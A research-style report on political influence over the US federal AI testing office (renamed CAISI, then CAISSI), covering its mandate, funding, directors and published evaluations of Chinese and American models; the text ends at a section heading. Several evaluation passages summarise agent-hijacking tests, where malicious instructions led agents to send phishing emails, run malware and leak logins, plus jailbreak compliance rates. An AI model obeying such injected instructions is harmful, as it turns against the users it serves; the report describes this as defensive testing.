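# Partisan influence on AI safety testing and oversight bodies

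## What does a government AI testing body do, and who can direct it?

Several governments employ small teams of specialists to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These teams run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might measure whether a model can break into a protected computer network, or how much it would help someone trying to make a chemical weapon. The United States has had such a team since 2023, and the United Kingdom has a larger one, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

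Government AI testing teams depend on people who have a stake in the results. Politicians fund the teams, choose their leaders and write their instructions, while the companies that built the models decide whether to provide them for testing. The dispute over whether party politics has distorted this work is mostly American and concerns an office that has had three names in three years.

### One office under three names

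On 1 November 2023, the US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute, shortly after President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency more than 120 years old. NIST had already been evaluating facial recognition programs since 2017, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). Developers submit the programs voluntarily, and NIST ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds.

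President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his return to office in January 2025, but the institute survived. That June, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST. An executive order of 29 September 2026 adopted "super intelligence" as the term for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. After the order, that autumn, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new names accompanied new political priorities, but the office has been the same one throughout, and this report calls it the Center.

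Lutnick gave the Center six tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the Center's official page in November 2026, repeats them almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The Center is to help write guidelines and voluntary standards. It is also to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for national security risks, compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and develop testing methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. The sixth task is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". This fits oddly with the other five, because the office that measures the hazards of American models also takes the side of American technology in arguments with foreign regulators.

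The Center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, put the sum available for the year nearer $15 million, because the Center also had a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund to spread over two years. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, estimated that a body able to handle the most serious risks would cost far more, between $67 million and $155 million a year. People who can do the Center's work would also earn far more at the companies it tests, a difficulty that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, raised with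 Congress in July 2026.

The Center has agreements with AI companies to test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the companies would give access to major new models before and after release, and the testers would suggest safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, and had renegotiated the older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy.

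Companies have their own reasons to sign. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presented rigorous testing as essential to public confidence in AI and announced a parallel agreement with UK AISI. But *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted at the time that the administration had not disclosed the details of the May agreements, so outsiders cannot check whether, for example, a developer may review a report before the Center publishes it.

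### One evaluation from start to finish

Judging from several documented cases, a pre-deployment evaluation, which takes place before a model's public release, usually starts with a choice of which risks to test. When the Center tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it looked at biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. A month later, its report on OpenAI's o1 covered only the first three.

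The staff make such choices within limits that politicians set. Lutnick told the Center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave the list open, but an official could use "demonstrable" to exclude a danger that researchers expect but have not yet produced in a laboratory. The White House can also broaden the Center's focus. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) notes that the plan advised the Center and two other agencies to prioritize research on keeping AI systems under human control. Both the Secretary and the White House can therefore intervene openly before any testing begins.

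Next, the testers need access to the model, which the developer controls. The kind of access greatly affects what they can learn. A commercial model refuses most dangerous requests, so a tester who gets only refusals learns something about its safeguards but very little about what it knows. The developer can help by turning off the filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards.

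Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the Center, UK AISI and a Microsoft team among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI gave at least some of the testers versions of the model without filters or refusal training, and the longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks. These are the most that any tester received, so the Center may have had less.

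A developer can also decline testing. In September 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model out of UK AISI's pre-release testing, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported, although UK AISI had tested the model's predecessor. The American agreements are voluntary as well.

The staff then test the model by setting it tasks, comparing its performance with that of older models, and trying to get around its safeguards. According to Brookings' summary of the results, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the Center's comparison models in every area. The testers also found that publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, still worked on it. Specialists from other parts of government may join the testing through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the newer agreements allow for work in classified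 settings.

This is probably the hardest stage for a politician to influence directly, because it consists of hundreds of small technical decisions that few outsiders would understand. A director can still move staff off a project, and a tight budget can cut it short. Published methods offer some protection. NIST has issued guidance urging evaluators to use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results, which would make it easier for an outsider to notice if someone had chosen the analysis to get a particular result.

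The developer usually gets the findings while it can still act on them. The law firm Burges Salmon describes one such case involving ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. The Center's testers found two unknown vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, would let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. Their demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day without having to be ordered to, which is the voluntary system at its best. But the flaw was easy to fix and clearly bad for business. A finding that called for months of delay would be a harder test of the system, and the developer would still decide what to do.

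The findings also go to the rest of the government. According to NIST, one purpose of the agreements is to give officials a clear understanding of what AI systems can do, and the TRAINS group is one channel for sharing that information. Anyone between the testers and the president, such as a director, a Commerce official or a White House aide, may press a finding on colleagues, soften it or withhold it. Those who receive it are free to disregard it because, as Transformer wrote in July 2026, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal obligation to listen to the Center.

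Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. The Center published its "pre-deployment" evaluation of o1 on 18 December 2024, thirteen days after OpenAI had released the full model, although the testers had done their work before the release. When a report covers an unreleased American model, the developer will want to protect its trade secrets, and officials above the director can withhold the report. Open-weight models are simpler because their developers put the internal parameters online for anyone to download, so the Center can test them without asking. In November 2026, its list of publications included assessments of several Chinese open-weight models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

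### What the Center lacks

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by Garance Burke of the Associated Press and published by ABC News, compares the Center's work to car safety regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public, and prescribes standards for manufacturers. The Center tests AI models and sometimes shares the results with the public, but it cannot prescribe standards for AI developers.

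Congress funds the US testing body, but as of July 2026 no law had established it or set out its duties. One secretary had renamed it and rewritten its tasks in a press statement. A later secretary could change them again, or perhaps close the body.

The Center also cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no law giving any agency broad regulatory authority over AI. The Federation of American Scientists listed subpoenas and guaranteed model access among the powers the government might need to add.

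The Center has no power to block a release either, though other parts of the government may be able to. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 through export controls, which are not among the Center's powers.

The Center's director seems to have no protection from dismissal. In April 2026 the White House removed a newly chosen director four days into the job, which suggests that the position has no fixed term and that removal doesn't require good cause. Arvind Raman has been acting director since August. He also leads the Commerce Department office that oversees the Center, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, so he is in effect his own supervisor. The main bill to establish the Center in statute would leave much of this unchanged. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the Secretary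 would still appoint the director, who would gain no protection from removal and no enforcement power.

Burke calls the Center an "independent division of the Commerce Department", which is true in an organisational sense. The Center has its own director, staff, agreements and publications, and it is distinct from NIST's laboratories. It is also separate from the companies whose models it tests, unlike a developer's own safety team. But American lawyers usually reserve "independent agency" for a body that Congress has placed outside the cabinet departments, often with leaders whom the president cannot dismiss at will. The Center is not independent in that sense, because its testers answer to the president through NIST and the Secretary of Commerce.

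### Direction, interference and the levers of control

A testing body is independent if it can choose its tests, reach its findings and publish them without approval from officials or companies with a stake in the results. For example, a crash-test laboratory is independent if its engineers can buy and crash any car they choose, then publish the score without asking permission.

Politicisation is the use of appointments, mandates, money or control of publication to make a technical body serve the aims of those in power. For example, a transport secretary whose government has just bought ten thousand cars of one make might replace the head of the car-testing laboratory with someone who agrees not to test that make until after the election. Partisan influence is politicisation that follows the interests or beliefs of one party, as when the laboratory is lenient with manufacturers who donate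 to the governing party and strict with those who donate to its opponents. A president's private quarrel with one manufacturer could politicise the laboratory without being partisan.

Capture means that a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, through personal ties, dependence or lobbying. It can happen without any politician's involvement. If a car-testing laboratory cannot afford cars and has to borrow them from manufacturers, its engineers may become reluctant to embarrass those manufacturers. The Center also borrows the most important AI models it tests from their developers. This is a reason to watch for capture, but it does not prove that capture has occurred.

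Political instructions to a testing body can be legitimate. Elections are supposed to change what government offices do, and somebody has to decide whether scarce testers should spend the year on bioweapons or on Chinese models. Lutnick's statement of June 2025 is a clear example of lawful direction. He issued it under his own name, it covered the whole field rather than a particular company, and anyone who disliked it could say so to him or to Congress. Even if someone thinks the instructions foolish, they are different from interference with findings, in which an official alters, suppresses or dictates a result because of what the result is.

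The same act can be legitimate direction or partisan interference. An official may withhold a report to protect a friendly company, or because the report explains how to get a model's help with a nerve agent. An official who expects an awkward result can also remove the subject from the mandate before anyone runs the test, which looks exactly like legitimate direction. Telling these cases apart requires knowing when and why the official acted, and governments are reluctant to put their reasons in writing. No statute specifies what the Center must test or publish, so it is unclear whether an official who withheld a report for a bad reason would be breaking any rule.

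People can steer the Center, for good reasons or bad, in several ways. Its mandate is published and its appointments are public, though the reasons for hiring or dismissing someone may not be. Funding works more slowly and is partly up to Congress, which sets the appropriation. Control over publication is harder to observe, because outsiders can't easily tell a withheld report from one that was never written.

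Whom the testers answer to from day to day can change without any announcement. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site, in which a White House official said that three senior staff would move from the Center to the White House. In the same report, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to co-manage the Center. In November two former officials, also unnamed, told the Associated Press that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics of the change feared that findings might be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the Center more prominence, and perhaps more money.

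## How have political priorities changed what is tested, and has it shown in the results?

The Center's first mandate came from a Democratic president and combined weapons testing with social aims. Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to share safety data on advanced AI systems with the federal government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation notes in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the order also required safeguards consistent with equity and civil rights. The institute's testers had the narrower job of finding out whether powerful models could help someone launch a cyberattack or develop chemical or biological weapons, and whether models might become deceptive as they advanced, according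 to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a March 2025 WIRED article.

The social aims were more visible in the consortium, a group of more than 280 outside organisations that NIST recruited to help with guidelines and measurement. When NIST called for members in November 2023, it asked for expertise in "responsible AI" and in socio-technical methods, which study a technology together with the people who use it or are affected by it.

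Fairness may never have been a large part of the work. Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research institute, attended NIST's first workshop for the new body that same month and asked that all of the planned working groups address concerns such as discrimination. Oduro (2025) recalls in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that NIST did not act on her request, and that the proposed group on Society and Technology became one on Safety and Security. Oduro is a sharp critic of what the Trump administration did later, so her evidence that the narrowing began under Biden deserves some weight.

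### The Republican case against the institute

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the effort was a route to censorship. In September 2024 he wrote to the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to ask what part it had played in drafting Biden's order and which federal grants it had received for work on misinformation or AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

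Two months later Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland and publicised the letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). He asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Centre belonged to the institute's consortium, and Cruz believed it had helped shape a NIST draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. His evidence was that the draft cited the Centre several times.

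In the full letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, Cruz argued more broadly that people who warn of AI's risks to "safety" mean disinformation, bias and environmental harm, and that they want standards so that officials can control what Americans see and share. He pointed to NIST guidance that listed misinformation and hate speech among the risks of generative AI. He also complained that the administration had signed an agreement on testing with the United Kingdom without direction from Congress, and had then failed to give Congress the text.

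The complaint about the British agreement is fair for a legislator to make, whatever he thinks of AI. The censorship argument has a basis in the NIST guidance, but it doesn't describe the institute's testing very well. In his letter, Cruz does not mention chemical or biological weapons or the use of AI for hacking, which were the testers' main concerns, and even the draft he singled out was about misuse.

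Not everyone who disliked heavy regulation disliked the institute. In late 2024, groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other organisations were asking Congress to fund it and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. JD Vance, the incoming vice president, had told a Senate hearing that over-regulation would help only the established technology companies. His concern was regulatory capture more than censorship, and those companies' support for the institute probably would not have eased it.

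### New words, and some new tasks

Trump ended the duty to share safety data when he revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office. He later called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fortune (2025) judged in February that the institute was "effectively done for anyway", after reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. By March, NIST had lost dozens of people, but the institute still existed.

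An executive order in January called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March, NIST added similar language to the agreement that consortium members sign. EMEA Tribune reports that the new text no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. Instead, NIST asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from, and asked one group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

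These instructions went to outside partners under an agreement that did not cover the Center's own testers. WIRED could not establish whether anyone in the White House had taken part in the rewriting, and it considered the effect on most researchers' work unclear. But Stella Biderman, who ran a non-profit that worked with the institute, told WIRED that the changes came "pretty much" straight from the White House. She added that she would not be surprised if the institute had needed to rewrite the plan to survive. If she is right, the staff may have changed the wording so that they could continue their work.

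Critics still thought the change in wording mattered. Smith (2025) noted that the previous agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in what models produce, and called the change short-sighted. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, contrasted the new language with NIST's long-guarded reputation for staying out of politics. "Fairness" in this field often refers to something engineers can measure. NIST itself had found that many facial recognition programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others, a result that the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation still relies on. An official who removes such questions from an agreement is choosing what to measure, even if that official calls them ideological.

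The British government had made a similar choice a month earlier. When it renamed UK AISI in February 2025, it announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or on disinformation spread by AI, Fortune reported. Labour was in power, so Republican politics cannot fully explain the retreat from social questions.

Lutnick's June 2025 statement briefly repeated Cruz's complaint. The U.S. Department of Commerce quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations" had long operated "under the guise of national security", and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute could neither censor nor regulate anyone. The six tasks that followed were less dramatic than the statement. They kept the testing for weapons and hacking and added competition with adversaries, including how widely people are adopting foreign models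 and whether those models carry foreign influence. Oduro noted that the old institute was supposed to work with universities and civil society as well as companies, while the new Center was to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Center to study frontier models from China, already one of these tasks, and to publish the results. In the same month Trump signed what became known as the "woke AI" order, which Michigan Public (2025) describes as a ban on federal contracts with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias. The examples of bias are diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism", which the order's supporters associate with the left. The order is the most plainly partisan of the 2025 documents, but it restricts what agencies may buy and did not set the Center's tests. The administration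 also planned to remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from federal AI safety guidelines, according to WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*.

In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and gave the group a new emphasis on innovation and adoption. Some of the old subjects remain. One of the six task groups works with an intelligence research agency on bias and misinformation in language models, so that analysts can rely on the models. Another studies the risks and impacts of AI, and NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security. NIST told members in the consortium's FAQ that much of the previous work would continue.

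A June 2026 executive order changed the Center's role more than its terminology. Trump assigned planning for the secure release of frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They were to consult Commerce through NIST's director, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation objected that the order left out civil rights and discrimination altogether.

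Executive Order 14434, the September order that introduced the term "super intelligence", changed almost nothing except terminology. As STL.News (2026) explains, the new term covers exactly the systems that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, at least until someone proposes another definition.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

A change of mandate could lead the Center's testers to study different models or test them for different things. The testers, or someone above them, might also describe the results differently or change them. The Center's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the best case to examine because it was the first big product of the Action Plan and a cabinet secretary took a personal interest in it.

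The Center published the evaluation on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks the Center had built with universities and federal agencies.

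DeepSeek's models did badly on security. In one set of tests, the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks for a user, while an attacker fed it malicious instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to obey the attacker. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

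In the same press release, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This is true of some of the results. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for the same models beside those of a newer Chinese one. A selection of these scores, given as percentages of tasks solved, shows the pattern.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
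| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

The best American model beat DeepSeek's on every benchmark in the table, but "trailing far behind" describes only some of the results. DeepSeek's model was far behind at hacking and close to level on general knowledge. It beat Opus 4 by 11 points in mathematics, and it beat gpt-oss, an American model that is also free to download, on four of these six benchmarks.

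The press release's heading on cost is also broader than its evidence. It states that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American models, but the evidence is that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Lutnick went furthest when he said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The only foreign models in the Center's evaluation came from one Chinese company, so the results are weak evidence about French or Canadian models.

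These broad phrases spread beyond the press release. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the term "adversary AI" to the evaluation itself. In the press release, that exact phrase is Lutnick's, although the description of the Center's tasks also refers to "adversary AI systems". In June 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd cited the evaluation in a letter about the Center, copied to several cabinet members (Budd, 2026). Most people who learn of the evaluation will do so through a headline or a letter, so exaggeration at the top of a press release matters even when the tables further down are sound.

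The comparison behind the security figures is also open to question. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a user who downloads one gets it without the kind of filters that OpenAI and Anthropic usually put around their models. If the Center tested each model as its users would find it, those filters would account for part of the gap between 94% and 8%.

The Center addressed this point in a later report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It tested the security of American models with the companies' filters on and of Chinese models without added filters, reasoning that each setup matched what users would actually run. It warned that the Chinese developers' own online services might give different results. This approach suits a business choosing which model to install, but it makes the results a weaker guide to how carefully each country's developers train their models.

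The most political measure in the DeepSeek evaluation concerned propaganda. The testers found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The ratio doesn't show how often this happened, and the press release gives no comparable figure for any other government's narratives. But Lutnick had openly asked the Center to look for foreign influence, and it is reasonable to ask whether a Chinese model repeats Chinese state propaganda. Suspicion of the Chinese government is also common in both parties. The measure reflects a political priority, but calling it partisan would require more evidence.

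The Center's next use of the measure makes deliberate slanting look less likely. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, CAISI reported that the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. (CAISI had added questions to the test, so these scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's.) Someone who wanted to frighten American users would not have reported that the model was "relatively uncensored" in English.

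### Later evaluations of Chinese models

By the summer of 2026 the Center was publishing more favourable findings. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, described the model as probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. It withstood more rounds of custom-made attacks than other open-weight models, though fewer than the American closed ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but helped with all of the testers' exploit-building tasks that were not openly malicious. The report includes no measure of propaganda.

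The testers made some effort to be fair to Z.ai. They reproduced the company's own results on two benchmarks to check that they had set up the model correctly, and they used its recommended wording for mathematics questions, without which the model scored 5% to 10% lower. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability, but on its own software benchmark the Center found the model well below even the older Opus 4.6.

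The Center compares models overall using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. On the Center's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points ahead will solve it about 91% of the time. The overall chart covers 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

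Officials have little room to favour anyone through the formula, but they have more through the choice of benchmarks. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, and by 19 points on PortBench, which the Center built and keeps private. There is an innocent reason to keep a benchmark private, since developers can train on a public one and make their models look better than they are. But outsiders can't check a private benchmark, so they have to trust the people who made it. A body that does much of its testing with private benchmarks therefore has more to lose from being seen as political.

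One way to earn trust is to test jointly with another government. On 23 July 2026 the Center and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model. According to CAISI (2026), they tested it on a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target machine. The best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The joint results put the American models well ahead, though British officials had no obvious reason to help Lutnick show that American AI dominates.

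The American lead reported by the Center has varied. CAISI found from testing in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December in overall ability and one from February in hacking. These results cover different models and partly different measures, so they don't establish a trend, but they make it hard to argue that the Center must always report a comfortable American lead. But a narrow lead is useful to people who want tighter controls on China, so neither a wide nor a narrow lead is politically neutral.

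### What happened to the American models?

The Center's 2024 evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet dealt only with the model's capabilities and safeguards, and its finding about jailbreaks was awkward for Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute* lists the evaluation as a joint American and British project, like the Kimi K3 work. The DeepSeek testers covered hacking and safeguards too, but they also measured price, downloads and political content. Price and downloads have no direct bearing on whether a model is dangerous. The testers measured them to answer questions about competition raised by Lutnick and in the Action Plan.

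The competitive purpose can reverse the meaning of a score. Poor hacking ability is good news in a study of hazards, but the DeepSeek press release presents it as one of the ways in which Chinese AI lags behind. Similarly, the GLM-5.2 report gives scores for several American models on a benchmark of exploit-building. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, tested with its outer filters off, scored 57.2%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The most capable attacker in that comparison was therefore American, and the report uses it as a point of reference for the Chinese model.

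The Center has continued to look for faults in American products. Its testers found the serious flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent after Trump had returned to office, and companies kept providing unreleased models. But the public sees little of this work. In July 2026 Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the Center. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, which alone may explain the difference. The Center may also have shared findings privately, and Transformer reported that the administration had stopped it from publishing assessments in June.

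Chinese models may be prominent because the Action Plan instructs the Center to publish on them, because the Center needs no developer's permission to test open-weight models, or both. These causes are hard to separate, but OpenAI's gpt-oss could help because it is both American and open-weight. The Center used it as a comparison in the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 evaluations. A full report on gpt-oss, with the same tests and an equally blunt press release, would be good evidence that the Center chooses models by access rather than nationality.

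### Words, subjects and findings

Two people familiar with the Center's role told Transformer that it was continuing its testing and research as it had since the Biden years. They are unnamed, and people close to an organisation often speak well of it, but the public evidence mostly supports their account. The Center worked on cyber and biological risks under both presidents, and its agreements with developers remained in place through three changes in political vocabulary. The international network of testing bodies that the Biden administration helped to launch also continued. Oduro had feared for its future in 2025, but NIST's list of the Center's publications includes it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, where its original name had included "AI Safety Institutes".

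Much of what changed is wording. The Center, the consortium and the network have all dropped "safety" from their names, but no one has identified a test that changed because of the switch to "SI". The March 2025 language about "ideological bias" seems to have had less effect on published testing than either its supporters or its critics expected. None of the DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM-5.2 evaluations measures whether a model leans to the American left or right.

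The choice of subjects has changed more, and the results match the documents. Lutnick asked for comparisons with adversaries, and the Action Plan called for published evaluations of Chinese models. The Center then published such evaluations, with figures on price, adoption and propaganda that followed from those instructions. NIST also dropped fairness and the tracing of AI-generated content from its requests to partners. Officials made these changes openly, so they count as direction rather than interference. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that the Center "has the right focus". Readers who care about discrimination will disagree with it about what the government should study.

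There is no documented case of an official changing a score or ordering a conclusion in any of these evaluations. The clearest distortion is in Lutnick's comments on DeepSeek, which claim more than the numbers support, but a careful reader can correct for it because the Center also published the numbers. Published evaluations are still limited evidence about political influence because they don't show what the Center left out.

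## How have the heads of the US testing body been chosen and removed?

Because no statute governs the job, the Commerce Department can choose the Center's director without Senate approval. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, appointed one director, who stayed for a year. Under her successor, Lutnick, the Center went about 14 months without a permanent director, had two between April and July 2026, and then had none again.

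### Elizabeth Kelly and the 2025 dismissals

Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director in February 2024. Before carrying out Biden's AI policy at the institute, Kelly had been an economic adviser in his White House and had worked on his executive order on AI. She left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. People who come from one party's White House usually leave when the other party wins, so her exit is weak evidence of a purge. She later joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute had tested while she ran it.

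Her staff were at greater risk of being fired. On Trump's first day, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider firing "probationary" employees. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that the word refers to people whom the government has recently hired, moved between agencies or, in some cases, promoted, and does not imply misconduct. Agencies can fire them much more easily than other civil servants. The institute was barely a year old and almost everyone there was on probation, so firing all its probationary employees would have left it with almost no staff.

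The threat to the institute was not carried out. In late February a federal judge found that the personnel office had no power to order dismissals at other agencies, and the office added a paragraph to its memo saying it was not directing any. By 6 March the Foundation for American Innovation had written that the threat "did not come to fruition". NIST as a whole still lost dozens of people.

The foundation regarded the danger to AI staff as an unintended consequence of cost-cutting, because probationary employees tend to be young and to work in areas new to the government. This seems right, since an administration determined to get rid of the institute could easily have done so in February 2025 but didn't.

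### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns as permanent director. Burns was a researcher known for studying how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. There are two accounts of why his tenure ended after four days.

The Washington Post reported that Burns had been asked to resign. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's account, the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was at the time in a legal fight with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

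*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article on the conservative news site The Daily Signal, reports the Commerce Department's version of events. According to the department, it picked Burns but then selected Chris Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

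Accounts differ on whether Burns was ever the director. Mitchell first wrote that he would leave the Center but later removed this, according to a note at the end of her article. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), however, describes a director hired and then fired within days. The disagreement may be only about when an appointment begins, since a person can be on the payroll before completing the paperwork.

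The two accounts of why Burns left are compatible. The White House could have objected to him because of Anthropic, and the department could then have picked someone else before he finished onboarding. The department gave no reason for changing its mind, whereas the Post's report explains the sudden reversal. That is a reason to favour the report, but the department's statements neither confirm nor deny the private decision it describes.

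### Chris Fall's three months

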